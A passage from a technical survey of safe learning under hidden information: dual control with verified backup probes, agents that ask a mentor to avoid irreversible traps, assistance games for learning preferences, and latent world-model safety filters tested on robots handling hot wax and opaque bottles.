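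A controller that cannot learn everything in time may still benefit from learning part of it. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of eight components has a fault, and the controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds before the fault becomes dangerous. After that, it must divide its protective effort among the components it has not cleared, and its output falls in proportion to their number. The rule for clearing a component keeps the risk of wrongly clearing the faulty one below one in a million.

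The controller identified the faulty component in only 10.6% of 100,000 simulated runs, but it almost always cleared some of the others and had 3.6 suspects left on average. Its average output was 39% of the maximum, compared with 16% for a controller that protected all eight components. This closed 28% of the gap between that controller and an informed one.

### Experiments that the controller can repeat

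Saligrama's positive result concerns experiments that are safe, informative and repeatable. A vehicle starts each episode at distance D from a wall, chooses its speed and then brakes as hard as it can. Its braking strength θ is unknown but lies within a known range. The highest safe speed is √(2Dθ), and the reward is the speed chosen. Each stop gives a noisy measurement of θ, and the vehicle then returns to its starting point.

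Braking as hard as possible is both the safest action and the informative one. Each return to the start restores the full stopping distance, so the information grows with the number of episodes instead of reaching a fixed limit.

The controller still has to use the information carefully. Suppose D is 1, θ is 1 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. A certainty-equivalent controller sets the speed from the average of its measurements. It has a 50% chance of hitting the wall in the next episode, just as the car that braked at an estimated distance was too late half the time. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less likely. After one safe episode, the chance of at least one collision in the next ten episodes is 82%.

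Saligrama's controller instead uses a lower confidence bound that, with high probability, stays below θ throughout the run. It starts by assuming the weakest brakes considered possible and speeds up as the bound rises. After t episodes the bound is within roughly √(log T / t) of θ, and the loss in speed is at most proportional to that error. Over T episodes, these losses add up to a regret of order √(T log T), so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the weakest possible brakes have θ = 0.5, a controller that always assumed them would give up 29% of the best speed in every episode.

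When it used the lower confidence bound, the vehicle never hit the wall in 20,000 simulated runs of 5,000 episodes each. The guarantee comes from the proof, which shows that the risk for a whole run is at most one in 25 million.

The proof assumes a single unknown constant and a cautious direction known in advance. Without a safe return to a common starting state, plentiful information may not be enough, because the controller might learn which mode of operation is best but have no safe way to reach it. Different experiments might also resolve different uncertainties, with no safe plan that resolves them all. Saligrama leaves open what happens in general when the available information grows without limit but more slowly than T.

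### Exploring only with a verified backup

*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) proposes a practical way to decide when a probe is acceptable. Its example is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that has to reach a goal when its planner is given only a range for the drag coefficient and a bound on disturbances such as wind.

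At each planning time, the planner first computes a backup flight to the goal, with a tube around the planned path. A feedback controller can keep the drone inside the tube for every drag value still in the range and every permitted disturbance. The planner then computes several probes of different lengths, which trade flight cost against information about the drag. Every probe must end on the backup path.

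The planner considers a probe only if a tube around it stays clear of obstacles and the total predicted cost of the mission, including the rest of the backup flight, stays within a budget. It picks the probe with the highest predicted reduction in uncertainty, after a discount for length. If no probe qualifies, the drone follows the backup. After each stretch of flight, the planner discards all drag values that the measurements contradict, which narrows the tubes.

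In a simulated drone flight with one unknown drag coefficient, a six-second probe helped cut the uncertainty by 88%, and the mission cost was 82.5% of that for a flight that never updated its range for the coefficient. With two unknown coefficients, it was 81.3%. The uncertainty fell by 88.8% for one coefficient but by only 34% for the other, because the drone was in a narrow corridor and many probes failed the safety test. Safety limited what the drone could learn, but far less than in the thermal example.

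In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared a newer version with three other planners. A passive planner updated the range from ordinary flight data without probing, and a weighted planner added a reward for information to the mission cost. The table gives results for three obstacle arrangements, with costs relative to flights without learning.

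| Planner | Mission cost | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0% |
| Passive | 70.9%, 78.2%, 78.2% | 98.3–99.8% |
| Weighted | 91.3%, 81.5%, 80.8% | 99.9% |
| Verified probes | 64.1%, 77.7%, 77.2% | 99.1–99.8% |

Most of the benefit came from learning at all. Verified probes lowered the cost by a further 6.7 percentage points in one arrangement and by about one point or less in the others. The weighted planner learned slightly more than the other planners but incurred too much cost in doing so.

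The drone in these simulations did not have the thermal device's problem. Drag acts on the drone whenever it moves, so even the safest flight is informative. The flight does not use up a margin that later safety depends on, and every probe returns the drone to the backup path. The simulations therefore show that a planner can choose good probes where safe ones are plentiful, but they do not test cases where safe probes provide too little information.

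The formal guarantee does not fill this gap. Assuming that a feasible backup exists at every planning time, it ensures safety and limits the predicted cost of exploration, but it does not ensure that the drone will learn anything. On the thermal device, a planner of this kind would reject every probe that exceeded the worn device's margin. It would stay safe, but with Gaussian noise it would be subject to Saligrama's limit like any other controller.

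The gatekeeper papers, however, assume bounded disturbances, which can make a large difference. Suppose the thermal sensor's noise is spread evenly between −0.87 and 0.87, which gives it the same standard deviation as before. With the cautious command of 0.032, each reading from a healthy device has a 1.8% chance of being lower than any reading a worn device could produce. One such reading proves that the device is healthy, and a healthy device produces one after 55 rounds on average, well within the worn device's margin. The theorem still holds, but the available information is no longer limited. This works only if the noise often comes close to its bound and the designer knows that bound precisely. If the designer overestimates the bound for safety, the decisive readings may never occur.

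Staying safe can take much less information than performing well. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves that when a system's uncontrolled motion is completely unknown, no controller can guarantee safety from a single observation of the state, but any stretch of recent history, however short, is enough. Their controller compares its last action with the resulting motion and corrects the action near the edge of the safe region. The method requires inputs that can push the state in every direction, and the designer must know which way each input pushes. The thermal device does not meet the first requirement, since no command restores its margin. It can stay safe by doing nothing, but that does not reveal whether it is healthy.

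Naveed and colleagues also tested their newer planner on a simulated racing car with unknown tyre grip. The car had no backup that was guaranteed to be safe by design, so the planner simulated each candidate plan 1,000 times, with grip values drawn evenly from the remaining range, and accepted it if the estimated risk of failure was within a set limit. With the limit at 5%, the car finished a lap in 76.4 seconds, compared with 77.1 with passive learning and 244.9 without learning. It spent 10.5 seconds on probes, while the weighted planners spent more than 70.

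In a separate test, the true grip was at the bottom of the range. The plan accepted under a 1% risk limit caused no violation in eight seconds of driving, but the plans accepted under limits of 5% and 10% both exceeded the tyres' force limit. One run at each setting is not enough to establish a failure rate. However, the planner limits the average risk over all the grip values it considers possible, and failures may be concentrated at the lowest ones. A plan with an average risk below 5% can therefore be very dangerous if the car has the worst grip. Saligrama's safety condition rules this out by applying the limit to each possible system separately, but it also makes learning about the thermal device so hard.

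## An agent that can ask a mentor: avoiding mistakes that cannot be undone

The controller of the thermal device could run some experiments before its first dangerous command, but other decisions allow none. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has observed indicates which is which. The low-reward state is a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never recover. The agent cannot test an action without committing to its outcome, so it needs information from elsewhere. One source is a *mentor*, such as a doctor who oversees a surgical robot and can show it what to do.

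### Why trying everything gives no protection

Most guarantees for learning agents assume that there are no traps, meaning states from which the agent cannot recover. They assume either that the designer resets the agent after each attempt or that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Some guarantees allow traps but ignore the damage, because they compare the agent with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent in a trap where every action is equally bad therefore counts as performing perfectly.

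An agent that meets even this lenient standard is in danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent's value (its expected future reward) approaches the best available from its current position, with probability one. Cohen and colleagues scale value so that 1 means maximal reward forever. They also assume that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1 (the "No Heaven" assumption).

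Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues proved that any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed number of steps could cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call this loss incapacitation, because an agent with any real power over the physical world could normally find a way to destroy itself.

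The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has a recurring opportunity to jump off a ledge but does so only ten times. A second environment could be identical to the true one until the eleventh jump, which brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that jump, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments. But in the second, the best possible value is 1 at every opportunity, and the agent's value never approaches it. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so it must jump infinitely often. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of survival is 37% after 100 jumps and 0.004% after 1,000.

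One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so his behavior could not be guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal.

The theorem is an argument against this standard and does not apply to every agent that learns. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own belief may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives nothing forever. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward is below 1%, and another attempt would lower the expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. Whether such an agent stops exploring before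 it reaches a trap depends on its initial belief.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. But Mentee is an idealised agent that keeps a belief over all computable environments, which no real computer can do.

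### How often the agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced this belief with a measure of how similar two situations are. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, which describes the situation in n numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, it takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and the regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

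regret = Π μ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μ(xₜ, agent's action)

The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice it would see only whether a catastrophe happened. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows.

The agent can reuse an answer because of an assumption called *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

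|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

In words, copying the mentor's answer to a similar input adds little risk.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that for any algorithm that asks the mentor about a share of inputs that goes to zero, there are problems in which the mentor is always safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in any other section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly risky in the middle, which satisfies local generalization. With L = 1, the wrong action's average risk is one in 40,000.

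Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the answer for at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it can only guess, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000. An agent that asked 10,000 well-placed questions would be safe here, but with narrower sections, the same construction works against any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The only way to avoid this is to keep asking in a fixed share of rounds, however long the run.

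In this worst case, every section needs its own answer, but real mentors often follow rules that connect one situation to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class's *VC dimension* is one measure of how hard it is to learn. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each input. In the example with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which has no upper limit. The class of rules "order a biopsy for every spot above a certain size" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule calls for a biopsy of the smaller of two spots but not the larger.

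If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated in small regions, both the regret and the share of questions can go to zero. The same holds for inputs chosen by an adversary if the class meets a stricter condition, a finite *Littlestone dimension*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the run, choose a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the class, and give them equal weights.
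2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, whatever the input. After each of these answers, lower the weights of the candidates that disagree with it.
3. In the other rounds, draw a candidate at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Check whether the mentor has prescribed that same action for a stored input within a set radius. If so, take the action. If not, ask, take the mentor's action and store the input with the answer.

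The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the added risk from each mistake to L times the radius. For longer runs, the algorithm uses a smaller radius and asks random questions less often. The total added risk goes to zero as runs get longer, even though the number of mistakes may grow.

### Acting only near known answers

Plaut and colleagues use spots on X-rays to explain local generalization, and the same example shows how the check works. Suppose a radiologist orders a biopsy for every spot of at least 6 mm. The agent knows there is a cutoff but not where it is. Its radius is 0.5 mm, and L is 0.01 per millimetre. For simplicity, the agent always puts its cutoff halfway between the largest spot that did not need a biopsy and the smallest that did.

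| Spot | Agent's proposal | Nearest spot with the same answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 mm | none yet | none | asks: no biopsy |
| 7.0 mm | none yet | none within 0.5 mm | asks: biopsy |
| 3.1 mm | no biopsy | 3.0 mm | acts, correctly |
| 6.2 mm | biopsy | 7.0 mm, too far away | asks: biopsy |
| 5.8 mm | biopsy | 6.2 mm | acts, wrongly |

The last patient has an unnecessary biopsy of a 5.8 mm spot. The spot is only 0.4 mm smaller than one that did need a biopsy, so the mistake adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the risk of irreparable harm. Without random questions, the agent could repeat this mistake on similar spots indefinitely. A random question about the 5.8 mm spot would move the agent's cutoff from 4.6 to 6.0 mm.

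The method fails if the agent judges similarity badly. If the danger rose abruptly at a certain size, two spots differing by 0.4 mm could need very different treatment. The agent does not have to know L, but it needs a reliable way to recognise an unfamiliar input, which Plaut and colleagues concede is far from trivial. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, without one, a single wrong action could mean certain catastrophe, and the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this is impossible in general, even when the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are well spread out.

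The agent must ask many more questions when each situation is described by more features. About 20 well-spaced answers cover spots of up to 10 mm, but with five similar features, covering every combination takes on the order of 20⁵, or 3.2 million. The general bound on the share of questions also falls more slowly with more features. If we ignore constants and logarithms, it falls to 10% after a million rounds with one feature, but only to 72% with ten. An agent whose inputs mostly fall into a few familiar groups may need far fewer questions than the bound allows.

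### Earning reward without falling into a trap

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so in the sequel Plaut and colleagues also require it to earn reward, in an environment with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They define regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so it includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. Under assumptions similar to those in the 2024 paper, they prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor can both go to zero.

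Safety and reward are linked because the agent never sees the payoffs. Its behaviour cannot depend on them, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states. In effect, drifting into worse states than the mentor's then counts as one of the catastrophes the agent avoids.

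Both guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor's small risks add up over a long run, so do those of an agent that only matches the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use the system at all unless there is a mentor who is almost always safe. A safe but mediocre mentor is less of a problem. Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can approach optimal reward if its mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one, though the proof covers only environments with a finite number of states.

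An agent can also reduce risk by asking its mentor "What would you do?" rather than "May I do this?" Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never carry out some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

These models also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, but a car about to run out of stopping distance cannot wait. A late answer may help little because of what the agent has already done. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents had a 78% success rate on one benchmark when they were told a task's missing goal a tenth of the way through, compared with 50% when they were told three tenths of the way through and 40% when they were never told.

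### When the hidden state is what a person wants

Often the missing fact is a person's preference. A common design first learns a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, from human feedback and then optimises it. This is a form of estimate-then-act, because the controller receives an estimate of what the person wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative, an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that the assistant cannot observe. A single policy both acts and asks, using a belief about the person's preferences. If the designer knows how the person will respond in each situation, the problem is a POMDP with the preferences as part of the hidden state.

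Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. Shah said on the podcast TalkRL that others had already proposed the assistance model, and that the paper explained why it was attractive. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy and cannot yet say which filling to use. The assistive robot makes the dough, waits until the person is free, and then asks about the filling.

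To see how much this helps, suppose making the dough takes two steps, and filling and baking the pie take one each. The person can answer after three steps. Three fillings are equally likely to be the right one. The right pie earns a reward of 10, a wrong one earns nothing, and every step reduces the reward by 1.

- A robot that acts on its present estimate picks a filling at random and finishes in four steps, for an expected total of 10/3 − 4, or about −0.7.
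- A robot that learns the preference before it starts cooking finishes after seven steps, for a total of 3.
- The assistive robot makes the dough, waits one step, asks and finishes after five steps, for a total of 5.

Every pie needs dough, so making it commits the robot to nothing.

Learning first and optimising afterwards is sometimes just as good. If the robot can learn nothing more once it starts, the expected reward of any plan equals its reward under the average of the possible reward functions, so the controller needs only that average. The two-stage design does worse when the robot could still learn during the task, as it could about the filling.

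Even a robot that cannot ask can prepare for an answer. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an agent that will learn the true reward function after a delay, at time t, and can learn nothing about it before then. Let b(θ) be the probability of reward function θ, and V_θ(s) the best the agent can do from state s if θ is the true one. Leaving aside any reward earned earlier, the agent should prepare by maximising the average of

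Σ b(θ) V_θ(sₜ)

over the states it might reach. Breaking a vase lowers this sum if there is any chance that the person values the vase, so the agent has a reason to avoid it without any instruction. The same kind of average misled the tiger agent under QMDP, but here it is correct, because the answer arrives whatever the agent does.

An agent can also find evidence of what people want in its surroundings, before anyone answers a question. Shah observes in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that people have already arranged their environment to suit themselves, so an unbroken vase on a table suggests that someone wants it intact. A robot that acted only on preferences inferred this way would tend to leave everything as it is. Shah therefore uses the inference as a starting belief, which the robot can revise as it interacts with the person.

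Assistance games are harder to solve than the two-stage problem because the assistant has to plan for what it may learn. Earlier studies mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer, while Laidlaw and colleagues worked with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

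### When the model of the person is wrong

To make good use of a mentor's answer, an agent needs an accurate model of the mentor. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers people who are still learning which option they like best, whereas many models assume that people already know what they want. A robot that mistakes their early experiments for settled preferences can leave them worse off than having no help. In simulations, a robot with the right model of the learner usually improved the learner's results.

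People can also know what they want and still teach it badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. Suppose seven of ten demonstrated paths pass close to a person and three stay farther away. If the robot assumes that each path has an 80% chance of reflecting the teacher's true preference, each one changes the odds by a factor of 4. The odds become 4⁷/4³ = 256 to 1, so the robot is 99.6% sure that the mug should pass close to people. Yet these demonstrations contain no information about that preference, and chance alone produces a split at least this uneven 34% of the time. If the robot considers later answers equally reliable, it will need four in favor of keeping a distance to return to even odds.

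Merker and colleagues' robot uses the variation in a person's demonstrations to identify which features the person taught poorly, and a language model to judge which features are irrelevant. It discards what it had concluded about the poorly taught features, keeps its belief about the well-taught ones, and ignores the irrelevant ones. It then asks the person to choose between two paths that differ in the uncertain feature, and explains what to look at. In simulations with few questions, correcting the belief improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method, and in a study with real users both the corrected belief and the explanations helped. However, an error in identifying either the poorly taught or the irrelevant features could lead the robot to ask about the wrong thing.

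Du, Tiomkin and colleagues propose that a robot assist a person by increasing the range of outcomes the person can reach, without inferring the person's goal. In their illustration, a robot that infers the goal wrongly concludes that the person wants to go through door B. A robot using their method opens doors B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person cannot fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

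## A cooking robot whose safety monitor learned from images

In the earlier cases, the agent did not know a machine's gain, a tiger's position or a person's preferences, but a designer had included that unknown in the model. Melting wax and pouring rice are hard to describe with equations, so engineers increasingly have robots learn a model from camera images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens to a safety filter built on such a model when the danger depends on something the images don't show.

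### Training a safety filter inside a learned model

A *latent world model* has two learned parts. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent*. A predictor takes the present latent and an action and computes the next latent. Engineers train both on recordings of the robot at work. For a safety filter they also train a classifier on moments labelled safe or unsafe, and it gives each latent a score that is positive for safe and negative for unsafe. For an image o and an action a, the three parts are

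z = E(o), z′ = f(z, a), r = ℓ(z)

The filter treats the latent z as the state. This gives it a state estimate, but no designer decided what the numbers in z represent.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied to latents the same reachability analysis that the vehicle with the beacon used. The value of an action is the lowest safety score along the path that follows, if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards:

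Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′) over all next actions a′ }

Suppose a pan of wax on a hotplate has a score of 0.6. If the robot lifts the pan now, the remaining heat lowers the score to 0.4 before it recovers, so lifting has a value of 0.4. If the robot waits one more step before lifting the pan, the score drops to 0.1, so waiting has a value of 0.1. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would reject waiting and make the robot lift the pan.

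The computer starts from a recorded moment, lets the predictor generate up to 16 further steps, and improves a fallback policy by trial and error within these predicted sequences. Researchers call this training in the model's "imagination". The robot does not have to try the actions on real wax, but errors in the predictor or the classifier can make the resulting values wrong.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) went further by letting the user choose the forbidden state at run time by supplying a picture of it. The filter then keeps the robot away from states whose latent representations are too similar to the picture's. This works for an area of a table that the robot must keep clear, but an ordinary photograph cannot show that a pan is too hot.

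### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

In the wax experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. The task controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images, which show temperature. Both learned from the same 180 recordings of a person operating the arm by remote control. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

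The colour-only filter failed because its fallback policy left the pan where it was, even though the filter often took over well before the wax overheated. Tests on recorded data suggest that the policy could not identify lifting as the safer action because the colour-only model predicted overheating either way. In one recording of the arm lifting the pan, the model wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to overheating. Overall, it predicted danger where there was none in about 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared.

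In a simulation, such a filter even learned to choose the dangerous action. A vehicle starts in a hot zone and must leave before it overheats, but burn marks appear in the colour images only after it has left. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle inside the zone, where the images show no damage even as the vehicle overheats. The filter with infrared accelerated the vehicle out of the zone.

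In the rice experiment, the robot had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice, without spilling. One world model used only camera images, and the other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. The filter here was simpler and stopped the robot if the world model's highest predicted probability of a spill over the next 16 actions exceeded a threshold. To test the predictions on their own, Kim and colleagues switched off the filter and had the robot tilt a full bottle 50 times. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

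Some of the camera-only model's optimism was unavoidable. Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle, so before any rice appears, images alone can rarely justify a probability much above 50%.

Kim and colleagues use the two experiments to distinguish two kinds of failure. In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not show whether the robot is currently violating the safety limit, as with the temperature of the wax. In a *prediction gap*, the robot can recognise a failure once it has happened but cannot reliably foresee it, as with the spilled rice, which the camera shows clearly.

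### Why high accuracy hid the problem

To find estimation gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure the *mutual information* between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty after it. Dividing I by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1. The exact value is hard to compute, so the paper calculates a lower bound from the predicted probabilities of a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output.

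Accuracy can be misleading when danger is rare. If 10% of moments are unsafe, a classifier that labels every moment safe is right 90% of the time, although it removes none of the uncertainty. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on safe moments and on unsafe ones, is 50%. The table shows the results for each sensor on its own.

| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
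|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |

Colour images of wax removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty, though their 87% accuracy makes them seem more informative than they were. Balanced accuracy would also have revealed much of this problem.

In the rice task, colour images score 0.962 because they show whether rice has already spilled, so this measure cannot reveal a gap in prediction. Kim and colleagues therefore also had each model predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predictions with what happened. The averages for the two rice models were still almost the same, because most cases were easy. The difference appeared only where the models disagreed about the outcome. The model with touch was right in about 75% of those cases, and in the wax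 task the model with infrared was right in about 94% of them.

Both tests need correct safety labels. In the wax task, these came from the infrared camera, so the designers could measure the gap only because they already suspected that temperature mattered and had a sensor for it.

### A quantity with no place in the model

When the vehicle drives away from its beacon, the computed variance of its position grows, and the filter can respond. This works because the designer made position part of the state. Kim and colleagues call such a quantity a "known unknown". In a learned model, the latent may omit a quantity that matters for safety, which makes that quantity an "unknown unknown". The model then computes no variance for it, so nothing prompts the robot to probe.

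Suppose a designer writes a model of the bottle by hand, with a variable for its contents and a 50% probability that it is full. Tilting a full bottle carries a penalty of 10, and leaving an empty one upright carries a penalty of 1. Without further information, the robot should leave the bottle upright, for an expected penalty of 0.5. Lifting the bottle to feel its weight would reveal the contents and reduce the expected penalty to zero, so lifting is worth up to 0.5. Suppose instead that a learned model gives full and empty bottles the same latent and predicts the same latent after lifting either one. No predicted observation would change the robot's choice, so the robot would calculate the value of the information from lifting as zero.

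A learned model can still represent the contents indirectly, as chance. If the same tilt spills rice in some recordings but not in others, the model may learn to predict a spill with some probability. But it then treats the spill as random, as if looking beforehand couldn't help predict it.

A designer who writes a model by hand can read through its named quantities and notice that one is missing. That check wasn't possible for the latent in the wax experiment, which had 544 unnamed numbers. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) therefore recommends starting an evaluation by listing the safety-critical states that the robot must be able to observe. For example, a robot that hands someone a glass must be able to observe whether it is hot, and a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one.

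### Extra sensors in training and stricter thresholds

To reduce the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With the filter from this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, without an infrared camera at run time. The training helped the model predict what lifting the pan would do, but it could not add information to the colour images, which still removed only 15% of the uncertainty about the label.

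The third filter still could not identify when lifting was necessary. On a brightness scale where 0.75 marks overheating, it took over at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with infrared input took over at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A cook using the third filter would often find that it took the wax off the heat too soon.

To address the prediction gap, they kept the same model but changed the threshold using *conformal calibration*. They collected the predicted spill probabilities for 50 action sequences that had caused a spill, and set the threshold at the sixth lowest. If later spills come from the same distribution, the filter will accept a spill-causing sequence with a probability of at most 6/51, or about 12%. With only 50 sequences, the method cannot guarantee a rate below 1/51, or about 2%.

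The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model. With a full bottle, each filter allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed the robot to pour in 30 of 50 trials, and the camera-only filter in 9. The camera-only filter therefore prevented most spills by blocking most pours, about equally often whether or not the bottle contained rice.

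### Detecting unfamiliar situations and wrong predictions

A learned model can also fail in situations that its training data did not cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicts a path into that area, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would let the car drive in.

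The filter treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It judges unfamiliarity by how much several predictors, trained on the same data, disagree about the next latent. Disagreement suggests that the data cover this combination of latent and action poorly. Conformal calibration on ordinary recordings sets the limit on disagreement, and the filter learns to avoid both exceeding that limit and known failures.

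The researchers tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. In 1,000 runs, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the new one. With the new filter it succeeded in 72% of runs, up from 58% without a filter, and the remaining 8% ended without a result.

Seo and colleagues ignore uncertainty that comes from randomness, because a filter that reacts to it becomes too cautious. When they counted it as well, failures fell slightly, to 18%, but 28% of runs timed out. Ignoring it is a problem, however, when a quantity is hidden. Predictors trained on the same images of opaque bottles could all predict that a tilt sometimes causes a spill. The situation would then look familiar, although the images don't show what is in the bottle. Seo and colleagues acknowledge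 that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates a related weakness with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as its model predicts. Because the predictors were all wrong but still agreed with one another, the disagreement score stayed below its limit until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the one that the encoder computes from the next image. The size of the recent errors determines a radius q around the next prediction ẑ, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius:

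V_cautious = min V(z) over all z with |z − ẑ| ≤ q

The filter increases the radius after an error larger than q and gradually reduces it after smaller errors. A cap keeps the filter from considering latents too far from the prediction. In the slippery zone, the errors rose immediately and the car turned away in time.

In a hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws and counted how many of the misses each filter prevented. When they fed the world model delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many misses as the best of the others. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, and it has no formal guarantee of safety.

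The filter would probably help little with the rice, because it reacts to errors that have already occurred. The predicted and observed latents can match well until the first grains fall out of the bottle. If the latent does not encode temperature, an error in predicting temperature cannot show up there until the wax looks different.

### When the encoder discards what the camera sees

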